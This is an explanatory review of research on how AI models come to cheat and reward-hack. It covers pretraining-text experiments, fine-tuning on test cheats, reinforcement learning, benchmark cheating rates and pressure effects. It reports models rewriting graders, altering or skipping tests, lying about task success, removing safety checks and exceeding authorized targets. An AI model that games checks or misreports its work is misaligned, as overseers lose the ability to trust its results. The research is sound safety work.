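To find out how pages about cheating affect a model, which counting them can't show, researchers have to train models that differ only in their training text and compare how they behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models are small by current standards, but each took about 20,000 hours of processor time on high-end AI chips.

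### Four models trained on different stories about AI

The first of four models trained on 550 billion tokens of unfiltered text. For the second, a keyword filter removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines as evil, like the film computer HAL 9000. The filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. The other two models trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% extra documents. Other AI models wrote these documents in forms such as news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction. The documents showed AI systems misbehaving in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other.

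The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions about what it would do as an AI assistant, with two possible actions for each. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the assistant's own. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action, meaning the one its developers would not want. The extra documents described the same situations as some of the questions, and the researchers held the other questions back to see whether any effect would spread:

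| Training text | Situations the extra documents described | Held-out situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI content filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents on misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents on misbehaving AI raised the rate of misaligned actions by only six points in the situations they described and not at all in the others. Even the six points are hard to interpret, because random choices would give a rate of 50%, and a score of 45% or 51% may partly reflect a small model choosing almost at random. The documents on well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, which carried over to the held-out situations.

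Tice and colleagues next trained all four models to hold conversations and to prefer better answers, using the same data for each. The model that had trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI now chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model did, reversing the earlier result. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behavior may be easier to train away if a model has seen plenty of it. The model trained on extra documents about well-behaved AI remained the best of the four. With instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

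The timing of the documents also mattered. Adding about a tenth as many, only at the very end of pretraining, worked nearly as well: after the later training, the model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2%. A text's share of the corpus is therefore a poor guide to its influence, even when the text is about the right subject.

There was only enough computing power for one training run of each kind, so it is unclear how much the results would vary by chance. The later training also left out reinforcement learning, which most leading developers now use. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

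The experiment's biggest limitation for the question of human cheating is that all these documents were about AI systems. The filter targeted AI content, so it probably left in articles about Atlanta's teachers or Wells Fargo's bankers, and the filtered model presumably learned from them as the other models did. The experiment shows that text about AI assistants affects how a model behaves as an AI assistant. Text about a dishonest banker might affect that behavior much less, since the banker is a different sort of character, but the experiment didn't test this.

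### Documents that describe reward hacking

In a 2025 Anthropic study, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues had a model write two sets of documents about a fictional world. In one set, Claude, Anthropic's own model, exploits its scoring system whenever it can, and in the other it never does. The documents discussed reward hacking but contained no examples of it. The team trained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that gave them an incentive to cut corners, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone with reported faults.

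In the largest model, reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on documents in which Claude cheats, and fell to 3.5% after training on documents in which it doesn't. In a separate model, Haiku, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after training on the first set and fell to 2.9% after training on the second. But one of the other models didn't cheat more after training on the first set. The definition of cheating was also loose, since one criterion was whether the writing was "overly complex or pretentious", and an honest model can easily write that way.

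Hu and colleagues also tested for more blatant cheating, in which a model replaces the function that grades its code. Haiku rarely attempted this. After brief training that taught it only how to format its answers, it did so in 0.02% of cases without the documents and 0.09% with them, so the documents may have quadrupled the rate.

Most of these effects faded after later, more realistic training. Attempts to replace the grading function fell to zero or close to it, and the increases in milder cheating became small. The team also warned that it had exaggerated the documents' influence by using so many of them (about 150 million tokens in the set where Claude cheats) and putting them all at the end of pretraining.

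One effect returned when the team later rewarded models for hacking. All the models hacked more, but those trained on the documents about a cheating Claude wrote about maximizing reward far more often than the rest. The documents may have changed how models reason about cheating more than how often they cheat. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found a similar gap between belief and behavior. Its documents convinced a model that reward hacking is compatible with good behavior, and the model kept this view in debate. But when the model learned to hack, the documents didn't prevent the wider misbehavior that tends to follow. Telling models during training that hacking was acceptable largely prevented this misbehavior.

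### Examples of cheating

A model can also learn from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) summarizes an experiment called School of Reward Hacks, in which fine-tuning on many low-stakes hacks led to hacking in new settings and sometimes to unrelated harmful behavior.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial examples of cheating on unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code works. The examples passed by changing the tests, skipping them or writing the expected answers into the code. This training had a limited effect on the model's behavior in other tasks. The model gave no malicious answers to 44 prompts that might draw them out, but it claimed to have used tools it didn't have, and removed safety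 checks that got in the way of its task, more often than a version trained on honest solutions. Fine-tuning on 6,000 pieces of bad advice had much worse effects. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed work by real people, including insecure code from public repositories and wrong answers to math problems. Fewer than 1% of the model's answers were misaligned as long as the fine-tuning hadn't made it incoherent, and fine-tuning on good human work had nearly the same effect. This is mildly reassuring about human data, but it may not apply to examples of cheating, since most people who get a math problem wrong are not cheating.

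*Countdown-Code* shows how a few examples of cheating can get into training data and how they affect models trained on it. The model is given an arithmetic puzzle, which it can solve or cheat on by rewriting the program that checks the answer. The researchers collected about 16,000 attempts by an OpenAI model, o4-mini, and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. Developers commonly filter data this way to remove bad examples, but successful cheats also pass. About 1.2% of the attempts they kept, or fewer than 200, were cheats.

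Models fine-tuned on these examples still almost never cheated at first. The researchers then trained them with reinforcement learning that rewarded any answer that passed the check. Six of eight models had not learned to cheat from this reinforcement learning alone, but after the fine-tuning, several of those six learned to cheat within 100 training steps, and one ended up cheating more than 96% of the time. That model cheated by rewriting the checker, as in the examples, while a model that had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone changed the puzzle's target number.

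Every example in the set was the same kind of puzzle, so the 1.2% is a rate for that kind of puzzle only. The experiment supports the idea that a little cheating in the right context can strongly affect a model's behavior. It doesn't show that human cheating has this effect, because the demonstrations came from another AI. One of the larger models, Llama 3.1-8B, never learned to cheat.

### Reinforcement as the source of cheating

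*Countdown-Code* combined imitation and reinforcement, but a model may learn to cheat without imitation. *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* lists three ways a model could learn to hack a task: by imitating human-written examples of the hack, by finding the hack by chance during reinforcement learning, or by learning to hack other tasks and generalizing to this one. If models mostly find exploits by chance, the amount of cheating in human text may hardly matter.

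Reinforcement can make a rare exploit common, provided that the model tries it at all. Suppose an exploit earns enough reward that the odds of the model using it double every ten training steps. Its rate of use would take about 100 steps to reach 50% from a starting rate of 0.1%, and about 66 steps from 1%. A tenfold higher starting rate therefore gets the model to 50% about a third sooner, but the exploit becomes common in both cases.

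*Countdown-Code* tested something like this by replacing 5%, 10% or 20% of 2,000 honest examples with cheats. One small model ended up cheating about 80% of the time with all three mixes, and a higher share of cheats only made it reach that rate sooner. In two other models, the 5% mix also led to a lower final rate of cheating, which the simple calculation doesn't predict.

The best evidence that reinforcement makes models cheat comes from Wang and colleagues, who describe two copies of a model in OpenAI's o3-mini family. Both practiced on the same kinds of programming task, but one had a weak grader that failed to detect changes to the tests. By the end of training, that copy tried to cheat about 80% of the time, and the other almost never did. Both copies had the same pretraining text, so it can't explain the difference, although it may explain why either copy could come up with altering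 a test.

Thaman compared two DeepSeek models with the same pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from examples after pretraining, cheated on 0.6% of tasks, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had reinforcement learning instead, cheated on 13.9%. Given the number of tasks Thaman describes, V3 probably cheated on 1 task out of 180 and R1-Zero on 25. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because V3's later training may have made it cheat less than a model fresh from pretraining would.

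*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Each of the eight test situations let a model score well by doing something unintended. This gaming increased in every pair, by 32% to 170%. It roughly quadrupled in coding tasks, which feature heavily in this kind of training, but rose by 43% in the others.

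These increases are large, but they also mean that the models were already gaming the tasks before reinforcement. A 170% increase means the earlier rate was 37% of the later one, and a 32% increase means it was 76%. Reinforcement therefore can't be the only source of gaming in these settings. Pretraining text could explain the rest, but at least some of the models had already had other training after pretraining, which could also have taught them to game.

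Models can also find exploits while in use. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), three models played series of games and kept a memory of earlier games. They often needed several games to discover a hack, but after using it once they almost always used it again. Two other models never hacked in this set-up.

A program can exploit a measure even without reinforcement or any example of cheating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review published by MIRI, describes a program that learned to detect pneumonia from labeled chest scans. It partly learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia, and it did much worse on scans from other hospitals. The review also describes a more serious case, in which OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months while the company, unaware of this, continued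 to train them. OpenAI patched the flaws in July 2026 and resumed training, but the models found another way in within days.

### How often current models cheat

Published rates of cheating by AI models range from 0% to 100%, largely because the tests differ. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling them, and recommends that researchers report what they counted, whether the model could see the scoring code, and whether the cheating stops when someone closes the loophole.

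In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven AI agents to build programs that make predictions from data. In one task, the same people or devices appeared in both the training data and the test data, so an agent could look up part of an answer instead of predicting it. Doing so raised the score the agent saw but didn't help on new data. Across all tasks, agents took such shortcuts in 57.1% of runs. An explicit rule against them lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

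*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) gave models 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests. One of the five contradicted the written specification, so a program that followed the specification had to fail it. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra describes another experiment, which the company built after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task in which the model could go beyond the target it has permission to attack.

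| Source | What counted as cheating | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaman | Taking a shortcut when an honest solution existed | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) |
| Prasad and colleagues | Exploiting a flaw in the data | 20.8% (Kimi K2.5) | 76.1% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Ozer and Nti | Passing the contradictory test | 0% (Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5) | 100% (Gemini 3.6 Flash) |
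| OpenAI | Going beyond the authorized target | 0% (GPT-6 Astra) | 48% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

A model can have a low cheating rate for reasons other than honesty. In Prasad and colleagues' test, Kimi K2.5 recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs, and it cheated in 46.8% of the runs where it did record them. GPT-6 Astra's 0% is impressive compared with its predecessor's 48%, but OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures in a test doesn't establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

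Cheating can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR estimates how many hours of human work a task can require before a model's success rate falls to 50%. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate for Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

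Rogero finds that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but that studies conflict on whether they cheat more often. Most of the figures in the review come from tests, but one comes from the research group Transluce, which analyzed real coding sessions and found severe cheating, such as flagrant lies about whether a task had succeeded, in nearly 2% of them. That figure is probably a better guide to everyday use than any rate in the table, because the tests deliberately include a temptation to cheat.

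### Whether models cheat under the same pressures as people

If models learned to cheat from people, we might expect them to cheat in the same circumstances. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested models in eight situations, one of which resembles that of a Wells Fargo banker under pressure to meet a sales quota. It is the last day of the quarter, the model is short of its quota, and it can reach the quota only by recording invalid sales, such as a colleague's. This was one of the situations with the most gaming. But the study didn't include a version in which the model had already met its quota, so the result can't show that the pressure caused the cheating.

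Ozer and Nti varied the pressure on the models. They told some models that they had already failed repeatedly and been criticized for it, threatened others with shutdown, and did neither to the rest. Half the time, they also warned the models that a human auditor would review every change to the files. In their preregistered analysis, pressure seemed to increase cheating and the auditor warning seemed to reduce it, but neither effect was statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

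The three models that cheated in the main study followed a partly human pattern. Their cheating rate rose from 68% to 86% after repeated failure but was 67% under threat of shutdown. Fear of being fired drove much of the cheating in Atlanta and at Wells Fargo, so a model that simply imitated those employees should have cheated more when threatened, though shutdown may not be similar enough to being fired for the comparison to work. The effect of the auditor warning varied by model. Kimi K3, which the researchers added later, cheated in 57 of 60 runs without the warning and 26 of 60 with it, much as Atlanta's erasures fell when monitors arrived. The warning had almost no effect on DeepSeek and Qwen models.

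Some of this may not have been cheating in the ordinary sense. The instructions told models to follow the specification but also said that a task would be accepted when all tests passed. When the researchers added that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was fine, no model cheated in 280 runs. The contradictory instructions therefore explain much of the cheating, but not why models didn't tell users what they had done. In their reasoning, models recognized the conflict in 97% of the cheating runs, but they explained it clearly to the user in only 30%.

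Ozer and Nti also asked models whether they *would* take shortcuts. Answering as themselves, models chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 dilemmas. When told to assume human impulses such as stress and frustration, they chose it in 64 of 700, nearly all of them from DeepSeek and Qwen. These answers were full of the excuses that criminologists have catalogued among human offenders, such as blaming circumstances or denying that anyone would be hurt. The models have clearly learned how people justify cheating, but they gave these excuses when asked to act human. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a shortcut in the dilemmas, yet it cheated in 86% of the programming tasks.

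*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) examines signs of pressure in models' internal activity. The researchers had three models write 1,774 short stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, none of which involved cheating. They compared the models' internal activity on the two kinds of story and used the difference to measure how badly a task seemed to be going. In one model, Qwen3.6-27B, this measure rose over the ten turns before the model tampered with a test and fell afterwards. Artificially reducing it cut cheating on one programming task from 97% to 39%, and increasing it on another task raised cheating from 41% to 87%.

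This is good evidence that a sense of failure, understood purely functionally, contributes to cheating in Qwen. The evidence is less clear for other models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the measure was just as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated, and in Gemma it rose before cheating on one test but not on another. Even in Qwen, 73% of the runs without cheating at some point reached the level typical of runs with cheating. Reducing the measure too far made the model stop cheating but start reporting that failed tests had passed.

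Qwen may have learned from stories about people that someone who keeps failing might cheat. Wang and colleagues have some evidence that models reuse such knowledge. They looked for patterns of activity in GPT-4o that became stronger after fine-tuning on cheating. One of these patterns was normally active in text that describes crimes, and boosting it made the original model more likely to sabotage oversight.

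Reinforcement learning could produce the same link between failure and cheating without any human examples. During training, a model gains little by cheating on tasks it can solve honestly, but on tasks where honest attempts keep failing, only cheating earns a reward. A model that learned from rewards alone would therefore come to cheat after repeated failure, as people do. Ozer and Nti similarly warn that a model may choose the same shortcut as a person just because it works.

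A better test would combine the methods of these experiments. Researchers could filter accounts of people cheating out of the pretraining text, as Tice and colleagues filtered out AI content, then run the same reinforcement learning, with the same loophole, on models trained on the filtered and unfiltered text. If human examples matter, the model trained on filtered text should find the exploit later or not at all. But the filter would miss hidden cheating, such as altered answer sheets, which would remain in both sets of text.
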